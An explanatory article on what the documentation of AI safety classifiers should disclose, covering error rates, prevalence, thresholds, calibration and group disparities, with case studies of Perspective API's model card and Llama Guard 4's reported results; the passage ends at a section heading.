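# What the documentation of a safety classifier should disclose before others rely on it

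## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are measured

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether content is harmful, such as a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a picture uploaded to a social network. It is one kind of safeguard, the general term for measures against the misuse of an AI system. Safety classifiers are widely used in chat applications, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety. Many organisations that depend on a safety classifier did not build it and cannot inspect it. They learn about its mistakes from the developer's documentation, so what they know depends on which error measures the developer included.

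### Where a classifier sits and what it returns

A safety classifier can check a chatbot conversation at two points. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call these tasks prompt classification and response classification. In prompt classification, the classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the chatbot answers. In response classification, it reads the chatbot's answer together with the message that led to it, and can withhold the answer. This second check can catch harmful answers that a user has tricked the chatbot into giving. A guard model is a language model that a developer has made into a safety classifier for either task. On a platform without a chatbot, the classifier checks posts and images as users upload them.

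OpenAI explains in the guide to its free moderation service for developers that when an application shows an answer as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only after the answer is complete. A developer who wants to block harmful answers must therefore either make users wait for the full answer or accept that some will read the text before the scores arrive.

A safety classifier usually returns a label, a harm category and a score. According to Liu and colleagues, most guard models first decide whether content is safe or unsafe, then assign unsafe content a category from a fixed list, called the harm taxonomy. OpenAI's service returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. A film archive would presumably allow that frame, while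 an app for small children would block it, so OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

Several kinds of readers depend on a safety classifier's documentation. An app developer wants to know whether the classifier is good enough to use. A large platform also has to estimate how many flagged posts its human reviewers will get each day. Another AI laboratory may put the classifier around its own chatbot, and it then inherits whatever the classifier misses. Regulators have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, often without being able to run them.

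Developers publish this information in two main forms. A model card is a short document that states one model's uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A system card is a longer report on a whole deployed system, such as a chatbot and its safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising system cards, on the argument that risk arises from the whole system and not just the model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images alongside system cards for its GPT-6 products, and Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries of its models that link to full system cards. Some documents use neither name. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, covers the purpose, training data, categories and tests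 of a single classifier, as a model card would. Whether a report covers a model or a system matters for error rates, because a test of a whole system counts the harm that got past every layer, and readers cannot work out from that number how much the classifier alone missed.

### Counting the errors

A classifier that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Take 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

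| | Actually harmful (100) | Actually harmless (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 198 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual error measures are ratios of these counts. The formulas below follow the definitions in Google's machine-learning course for beginners.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 / 100, or 90%.
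- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, here 90 / 288, or about 31%.
- F1 score = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Here it is 180 / 388, or about 46%.

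The list leaves out accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, because a program can score well on it without catching any harmful messages. The classifier above is 97.9% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, since 9,900 of the 10,000 messages are harmless.

The classifier's precision is only 31%, meaning that more than two out of three flags are mistakes, even though its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. This is because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones so heavily that 2% of the harmless messages is more than 90% of the harmful ones.

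### Why prevalence has to be stated

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, and it was 1% in the example. Test sets often have far more harm in them than real traffic does, since a developer who wants to measure recall needs plenty of harmful items to measure it on. Here is the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, on four sets of 10,000 messages:

| Prevalence | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
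|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 100 | 98% | 94% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 180 | 83% | 87% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 198 | 31% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 200 | 4% | 8% |

A developer who tests on the first set can truthfully publish a precision of 98%. A platform with 1% harmful traffic that relies on this figure will expect two wasted reviews in every hundred but get 69. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes the mistake as treating precision as a property of the detector alone, when it depends on both the detector and the data.

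Diagnostic tests in medicine have the same problem. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. When half the patients have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when 5% have it, only 19% are. The paper concludes that comparing two tests by the share of their positive results that are correct is valid only if the populations had the same prevalence. The same applies to safety classifiers.

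Readers who have the right numbers can do the conversion themselves. The formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

A platform can predict roughly what share of its flags will be correct by combining the developer's figures for recall and false positive rate with an estimate of prevalence in its own traffic. It can also calculate the false positive rate needed for a given precision. At 1% prevalence, with recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for precision to reach 90%.

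The conversion assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the classifier moves to new data, but they may not. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial built on invented data sets, caution that when prevalence changes in real data, the kinds of cases tend to change too. For example, the harmful messages on a gaming forum may be harder to detect than those in the test set. The formula therefore gives a first estimate, which a deployer should check against a labelled sample of its own traffic.

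Even this estimate is impossible without the prevalence of harm in the test set. Suppose a model card reports only 98% precision and 90% recall. If half the test set was harmful, the false positive rate is 2%, but if nine-tenths was harmful, the same precision and recall imply a rate of 18%. In traffic that is 1% harmful, a classifier with the 2% rate raises 198 false alarms for every 90 harmful items it catches, and one with the 18% rate raises 1,782.

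The F1 score does not help, because it is also identical, at 94%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 ignores true negatives, the harmless items that the classifier rightly left alone. They recommend a different single number, balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall on harmful items and recall on harmless ones and does not change with prevalence. The two rates are more useful to a deployer separately, though, since a missed threat and a wrongly blocked customer rarely do equal harm.

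F1 also depends on which class the developer counts as positive. In the example with 1% harm, F1 is 46% when "harmful" is the positive class and 99% when "harmless" is. Baygin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the positive class beside every F1 value and to report the prevalence and the number of cases in each class.

A rate measured on fewer cases is less precise. A classifier that gets 38 out of 40 items right has a measured rate of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval that Baygin and colleagues calculate for it runs from about 84% to 99%. With 3,800 right out of 4,000, the interval runs from 94% to 96%. Recall is measured only on the harmful messages, so if a test set of 10,000 messages contains only 40 harmful ones, the recall figure is based on those 40.

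### The threshold

A safety classifier usually gives each item a score and flags the item if the score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful items. Every figure in the tables above holds for one threshold only. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against the obvious choice of 0.5 when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, or when what the classifier is meant to detect is rare.

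Baygin and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold can change a classifier's results. They applied five thresholds to one set of scores for 2,000 invented cases, a tenth of them positive. They had picked one threshold, 0.568, because it gave the best F1 on separate validation data, and it gave 78% recall and 70% precision. A threshold of 0.28 gave 95% recall and 35% precision. When they weighted a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best-F1 threshold had the worst total of the five, and 0.28 had the best. A developer who reports results at the best-F1 threshold has in effect decided for every deployer how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, and deployers may weigh those errors quite differently.

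A single pair of error rates is limited documentation for a classifier with an adjustable threshold. A table of recall and false positive rate at several thresholds would let a crisis helpline and a shopping site each choose a suitable threshold.

### Four things the basic rates leave out

Recall and the false positive rate, reported with the threshold and the make-up of the test set, describe a classifier's average performance on one collection of content. Deployers must make at least four further decisions, and each needs its own measurement.

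**Attack success rate** is how often deliberate attempts to get harmful content past a safeguard succeed. It helps readers judge whether to rely on the classifier against people who are trying to beat it. Recall can't replace it, because an ordinary test set may contain few items written to fool the classifier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates from different tests often cannot be compared, because the tests differ in what counts as a success, which harmful requests the attackers start from, and what resources the attackers have. An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of tries. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 tries gets through about 64% of the time. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported rate of 2% unless the developer says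 whether it is per attempt or per attacker.

**Calibration** affects where to set the threshold. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, is the average gap between the scores and the actual rates of harmful items. With calibrated scores, a deployer can calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the deployer should flag everything above 1/21, or about 0.05. In the invented example, the threshold with the lowest weighted error was 0.28, a sign that those scores were not probabilities. Good error rates do not guarantee calibration. Baygin and colleagues rescaled one set of scores so that they went from underconfident to far overconfident, while the ranking of the items and the accuracy at 0.5 stayed the same. Calibration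 can also lapse after a deployer has relied on it. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

**Subgroup error** means error rates reported separately for groups of people, dialects or languages. Mitchell and colleagues also want rates reported for combinations of groups, such as older women or younger men. An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a tenth of the 9,900 harmless messages in the first example are in a minority dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 11% of those and 1% of the others. The overall false positive rate is still 2%, but messages in the dialect account for 109 of the 198 false alarms. A platform that sees only the 2% has no reason to look for the problem, and the people affected have no figure to cite when they complain.

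**Coverage** is the extent to which the developer has tested the classifier on the harms in its taxonomy and the harms the deployer actually faces, and has reported the results. A deployer can use it to identify which harms need another tool. The first gap to look for is a harm the classifier was never meant to recognise. OpenAI's moderation service takes both text and images, but 7 of its 13 categories, including harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors, work on text only. OpenAI states that the service returns a score of 0 in those categories for an image sent without text. An app developer who has not read this could easily take the 0 to mean the image is fine.

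Documentation may also list a category without publishing a result for it, or include its result only in an average. In an invented example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with three classes has an F1 of 89% if every item counts equally and 71% if every class does. The rarest class, with 5% of the items, has an F1 of 44%. If that class were instructions for making weapons, a deployer would want to know its separate score.

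## Perspective API: the model card that reported errors by group

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text for toxicity, which its makers define as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment sections. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day.

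Perspective's toxicity classifier was among the first models to get a model card. Mitchell and colleagues presented their model card proposal at a conference in January 2019 with two worked examples, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for Perspective. Co-author Lucy Vasserman worked at Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, so the Perspective card is a developer's account and not an outside audit.

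### What the card reported

Jigsaw meant the classifier to support human moderators and to give commenters feedback as they write. The card excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. The first exclusion affects how to read the rest of the card, because a false alarm does little harm if a moderator reviews it and much more if software deletes the comment. However, the card gives no error rate to support this exclusion. The operator of a small website with no moderators would have known that Jigsaw advised against automatic deletion, but not how many harmless comments would be deleted if the site did it anyway.

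The training data came from online forums, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, and crowd workers had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The test used artificial sentences, made by putting different identity terms into the same slot of toxic and harmless templates, so that "gay" and "Canadian" appeared in otherwise identical sentences. Any difference in their scores must therefore come from the word. Real comments do not allow this comparison because some groups attract far more abuse than others. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

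The card shows results for version 1 of the classifier beside results for version 5. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched complaints from early users, and version 5 treated the terms much more evenly. The results appear as a chart, but a report by Jigsaw staff gives exact values for a similar comparison. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, ran versions 1 and 6 on about 77,000 template sentences with 50 identity terms, half of the sentences toxic:

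| Identity term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 |

### How to read pinned AUC

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a classifier ranks items, without needing a threshold. Here it is the share of all possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment in which the toxic comment gets the higher score. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5.

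Pinned AUC applies this to one group at a time. For the word "gay", the tester builds a set in which half the sentences contain "gay" and the other half are drawn at random from the whole test, then computes the AUC of the combined set. The mixing is necessary because a classifier might rank the sentences containing "gay" perfectly among themselves while scoring all of them too high, which shows up only when they are compared with other sentences.

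A single pinned AUC can make a serious fault look mild. Borkan and colleagues show that it is a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs, one for each way of pairing harmless and toxic sentences from the group and the background. Wrongful flagging shows up in the pairing of harmless sentences about the group with toxic sentences from the background. With balanced data, each pairing counts for a quarter of the average. Suppose the classifier scores 0.99 on the other three pairings and 0.51 on this one, barely better than chance. The average is then 0.87, which is what version 1 got for "gay". The real scores may have been less extreme, but a reader who sees only 0.87 cannot rule these out.

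Pinned AUC also depends on the make-up of the test set. When Borkan and colleagues removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", version 1's score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 although the classifier had not changed. This happened because the pairs that reveal the bias fell from 25% of all pairs to about 17%. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Jigsaw's researchers therefore proposed replacement metrics that report the pairings involving the group separately instead of averaging them.

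Moderators need information that even the better metrics don't provide. A newspaper that holds back every comment scoring above 0.7 needs to know what share of harmless comments about gay people it will hold back. That share is the false positive rate for one group at one threshold, and the newspaper can't calculate it from an AUC.

### What the proposal asked for and the card left out

Mitchell and colleagues asked for a good deal more than they provided for Perspective. They wanted developers to state the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it, ideally with a slider that lets readers see the results at other thresholds. They recommended publishing all the main error rates, with confidence intervals, and saying which kind of error the developer had tried hardest to avoid. Test data should resemble typical use and also include difficult cases. Their card for the smile detector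 came much closer to this standard:

| Item requested | Smile detector card | Perspective card |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | False positives, false negatives and two related rates | None; pinned AUC only |
| Threshold | 0.5 | None |
| Confidence intervals | 95% | None mentioned |
| Results by group | Age, gender and combinations | Identity terms in the text |
| Test data | Real photographs of celebrities | Artificial sentences |

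The card discloses the last item, warning that the artificial sentences cover "only a small set of very specific comments".

The card did not recommend a threshold, so people chose their own. Jigsaw published threshold guidance elsewhere, but Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often turned scores into yes-or-no labels at ad hoc cut-offs, such as 0.7, without reporting them.

The card also covers only the people whom comments mention, not the people who write them, so a Perspective user could have read all of it without learning that dialect was a risk. A speaker of African American English can get a high score without naming any group. In the year of the conference, Maarten Sap and colleagues published evidence that this was happening. They trained classifiers on widely used hate-speech data and found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others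 to be labelled "offensive", according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

### What the scores meant

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument to study online discussions, filter training text for language models, or grade what those models wrote. The review lists several facts that the researchers needed but that the documentation left out or made hard to find.

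Jigsaw discloses in its technical documentation that it normalised Perspective's scores against a data set that was half toxic and half harmless. Few comment sections have such a high share of toxic comments. Suppose a score of 0.8 is accurate on the balanced set, so that four in five comments with that score are toxic. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, and with nothing else changed, the odds that a comment scoring 0.8 is toxic drop from 4:1 to 4:99, or about a 4% chance. A moderator who reads 0.8 as "80% likely" would overestimate that chance by a factor of about 20.

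Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 to 90 English words. The published documentation does not mention this limit, which outside researchers reported in 2023. A long comment that begins politely and ends with a threat could get a low score, and a platform that had tested the service only on short comments would have had no reason to suspect the limit.

The labels did not match the public definition either. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Its instructions for the crowd workers, which it published in part, let them apply the label if either condition was met. A rude joke among friends would count as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Recall against these labels therefore measures how well the classifier imitates the crowd workers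 rather than how well it finds toxicity as defined.

Jigsaw also did not document who the crowd workers were. Hartmann and colleagues argue that without this information, outsiders can measure the classifier's group disparities but cannot explain them. If the classifier flags a dialect too often, the cause might be the workers' attitudes, their instructions or the choice of comments, and each would need a different fix.

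### Retraining without version numbers

Mitchell and colleagues wanted each card to state the model's version and how it differed from the previous one, and they used the contrast between versions 1 and 5 to argue for a new card with every release. But Jigsaw retrained Perspective without a public changelog or a way to call older versions. It announced some updates in an online group, where it also said it could not notify users of every change.

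In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how this affected published results. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored every sentence with Perspective by September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. The creators then split each sentence into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation.

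Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports the net fall as 49%, but its counts give 46%. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the range fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

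Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. The prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words in unusual forms, which the older model had missed. The newer classifier may well have been better, but a platform that applied a fixed threshold to similar text would have seen its flags fall by almost half, with no way to tell whether its users had become more polite or Jigsaw had changed the model.

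The changes also altered comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 models partly by the share of their answers that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM's maintainers scored each model's answers when they added it, so different versions of Perspective had scored different models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the answers in April 2023, when HELM had been running for less than six months. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which shifted 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. No other model moved more than five places, and the least toxic models hardly moved. Several of these least toxic models came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.

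The paper recommends that providers of such services number their versions and announce every update. For benchmarks, it recommends a fixed control set of texts that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers need to redo the older results. A platform could detect an unannounced update in the same way by rescoring a few hundred of its own labelled messages, but this would not restore the old version. OpenAI's upgrades to its moderation service carry the same risk, because developers can call the service by a name, "omni-moderation-latest", that does not specify a fixed version, as Hartmann and colleagues note.

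Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to rescore old text or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets as a record. They included the time of each query because no version number was available.

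### More open than most

Perspective's faults are well known largely because Jigsaw published so much about it. The company released model cards, research papers, training data and its own tests for bias, and it ran a public competition on bias. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Perspective but call this transparency uncommon among commercial services. They caution against inferring that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

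The card also compares well with later documentation. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked 132 public model documents, most of them presented as model cards, against the 2019 proposal. Only 32% described uses to avoid, 35% discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% gave concrete measurements on ethical questions, all of which the Perspective card did.

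Jigsaw also worked to reduce the group errors it published. After users complained about version 1, it measured the problem and publicly described its remedies, and later versions scored far better on the same kind of template sentence. The improvement might be limited to such sentences, since Jigsaw knew about that test when it made the repair.

Later evidence suggests that at least part of the repair carried over to other text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, sorted a sample of each service's false alarms by apparent cause. Neutral sentences flagged for containing an identity term made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms, against 15% to 27% for the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. However, slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false alarms, the highest share of the five.

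### Group errors in current moderation tools

The 2025 audit is the broadest recent test of commercial services. Its authors sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public collections of hateful and harmless text. Each collection was half hateful. The results for two of the services show how far a classifier's error rates depend on the test:

| Test set | Perspective: false positive rate | Perspective: hate missed | OpenAI: false positive rate | OpenAI: hate missed |
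|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (implicit, mostly machine-written) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Civil Comments (explicit, long) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| SBIC (implicit, real) | 21.8% | 55% | 9% | 53.4% |
| HateXplain (explicit, short) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |

A developer could publish any one row of this table truthfully and leave a very different impression from the next row.

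The differences between groups were sometimes extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Like Jigsaw, the auditors also swapped words for minority groups with their majority counterparts and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most consistently across all services and samples, and "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average. Only one of the five providers disclosed a model version, so readers cannot easily tell which of these findings still hold. OpenAI's current moderation model, for instance, dates from September 2024, a month after the audit ended.

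Newer evidence on dialect comes from *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model rewrote each of 4,616 requests in standard American English, about half of them harmful, in five other varieties of English. The meaning stayed the same, so any change in the filter's decision should come from the wording.

The filters made opposite kinds of error. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless requests in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones in standard English, and even fewer in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%).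 A deployer who checked only for false alarms would have judged OpenAI's service fair to all the dialects.

To test whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typing errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so it was reacting to the Chicano English dialect itself. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's service, where typing errors alone explained more than half of the drop for Jamaican English. The study's main limitation is that no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect requests, and real speakers may write differently.

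The same paper shows that a high average can hide poor accuracy on some dialects and content types. A filter trained only on standard English had a mean accuracy of 95% across all the varieties, but 68% in the worst combination of dialect and content type. Replacing as little as 1% of the training data with dialect examples nearly closed the gap in false alarms. This fix was probably easier than it would be in practice, because the same language model wrote the dialect text for both training and testing.

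Guard models show group differences too. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, gave three of them sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows the share of sentences that each model flagged, according to whom the sentence mentioned:

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
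| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These are flag rates, not error rates. At least one older filter had already flagged every sentence in the sample, and web text that mentions women or transgender people may contain more sexual material, which a guard model could be right to flag. Stranisci and colleagues had two students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. That points to many false alarms, but the sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so it does not give a false positive rate for ordinary text. A developer with a labelled test set could settle the question by publishing false positive rates for each group.

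Such rates still need care, because the test items may differ between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examines language models used as hate-speech classifiers. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Among sentences built on the same template, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test contained such sentences for only some groups. Differences in missed hate persisted when the template was the same. A card that gave only the raw rates would overstate how much the group's name affects the classifier, while one that gave only template results, as Perspective's does, would not show that the classifier blocks people who use reclaimed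 slurs about themselves.

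## Llama Guard 4: error rates on a private test and a list of hazards

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 gives recall and the false positive rate, the two figures missing from the Perspective card. Llama Guard 4 is a guard model that developers can download and use with their own chatbots. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) dates its release to 29 April 2025, and it still appears to be the newest version. Meta's documentation calls it "our latest safeguard model", and *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark from August, includes no later Llama Guard in its comparison.

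### Design and list of hazards

Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a larger language model. Each of Scout's specialised layers has sixteen sub-networks that process different inputs and one shared sub-network that processes every input. Meta kept only the shared sub-network in each of these layers. It then trained the smaller model to classify content, using about three text examples for every example with images. The model has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor.

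Like most guard models, Llama Guard 4 labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and adds codes for any hazards it finds. Its model card, also on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 14 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. Code interpreter abuse means misusing a chatbot's ability to run code, for example to attack the computer that runs the code.

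The first 13 hazards come from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops tests for AI. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, chose harms that are crimes in most countries or that pose a heightened risk to society or to individuals. They cautioned that the list was not comprehensive and that they had not tested it beyond English text. Meta added the 14th hazard, code interpreter abuse.

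### The published results

The card's only table of results covers just response classification, in which the model checks a chatbot's answers. The last three columns give the change from Llama Guard 3 in percentage points.

| Content | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Recall change | False positive change | F1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 | −3 | +8 |
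| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 | −1 | +17 |

Llama Guard 4 therefore missed 31% of the harmful answers in English, 57% of those in other languages and 59% of those in conversations with one image. The F1 scores support Meta's conclusion that it matches or exceeds the overall performance of Llama Guard 3, although recall in other languages fell slightly. The largest gain, on tests with several images, comes from an uneven comparison. The older image model accepts only one image, so Meta gave it just the last image of each set, as the card discloses.

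### Working out precision

The card does not give precision, but a reader can estimate it from F1 and recall. For English text:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.61 × 0.69) / (1.38 − 0.61) ≈ 0.55

About 55% of the flags on Meta's English test were correct. The share of harmful items in the test then follows from the false positive rate:

prevalence = (precision × false positive rate) / (precision × false positive rate + (1 − precision) × recall) ≈ 0.16

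Because Meta rounded its figures, the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 15% to 17%.

Both estimates depend on how Meta calculated its averages, which the card does not specify. According to the card, the English and image figures give equal weight to each of the first 13 hazards. If Meta weighted the test items and then calculated each measure once, the estimates hold. If it calculated 13 separate F1 scores and averaged them, the estimates are only rough, because an average of F1 scores has no fixed relation to average recall.

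A forecast for real traffic avoids this problem because it needs only recall and the false positive rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 1% are harmful. Llama Guard 4 would catch 69 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flag 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision would be about 6%, so a developer who blocked every flagged answer would block about 16 harmless answers for each harmful one.

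The false positive rate in actual use could be lower than 11%. Developers often fill safety tests with harmless items that look dangerous, and a classifier will make fewer mistakes on ordinary content such as recipes and holiday plans. The card does not describe the harmless items in the test, so a deployer cannot tell whether 11% is a reasonable forecast or far too high.

### The same model on two private tests

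Meta describes the test set as in-house. The card does not state how many items it contains, where they came from, who labelled them or what share is harmful. An earlier card shows how much these details can matter. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* also reports response classification of English text on an in-house test. Subtracting the changes in the newer table gives a second set of results for the same model:

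| Llama Guard 3, English answers | Its own card | Implied by the Llama Guard 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 93% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 14% |
| F1 | 94% | 53% |

A developer who chose Llama Guard 3 expecting it to miss 7% of harmful answers would learn from the Llama Guard 4 card that it missed 35% on a different test.

Prevalence explains only a small part of the gap. The figures on the older card imply that about 43% of its test items were harmful. If 16% had been harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would still give an F1 of 87%. The rest of the drop must come from the items or the weighting. Meta may have made the test harder on purpose, which would be to its credit. Equal weighting may also have given more influence to hazards the model handled badly. The newer card does not mention the discrepancy.

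Results on public tests also vary widely. Red Hat AI ran Llama Guard 4 on several of them and measured an F1 of 73% on BeaverTails and 96% on AdvBench Behaviors. The second figure is exactly the F1 that follows from the measured recall of 93.1% and a precision of 100%. Precision is always 100% when a test contains only harmful items, so the 96% does not measure false alarms.

Meta has a good reason to keep its test items private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. MLCommons keeps the official test prompts for its chatbot benchmark secret too. But *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first full version of the benchmark, discloses that there are 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and explains how outside suppliers wrote them. MLCommons also publishes a tenth of a matching practice set. Meta could describe its test in similar detail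 without revealing the items.

The card gives no confidence intervals, but even the number of test items would let readers estimate them. If the English test had 1,000 items, about 160 of them harmful, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 61% to 76%, and the four-point gain over Llama Guard 3 would amount to about six more harmful items caught. With 10,000 items and the same share harmful, the interval would run from about 67% to 71%.

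### No error rates for users' messages

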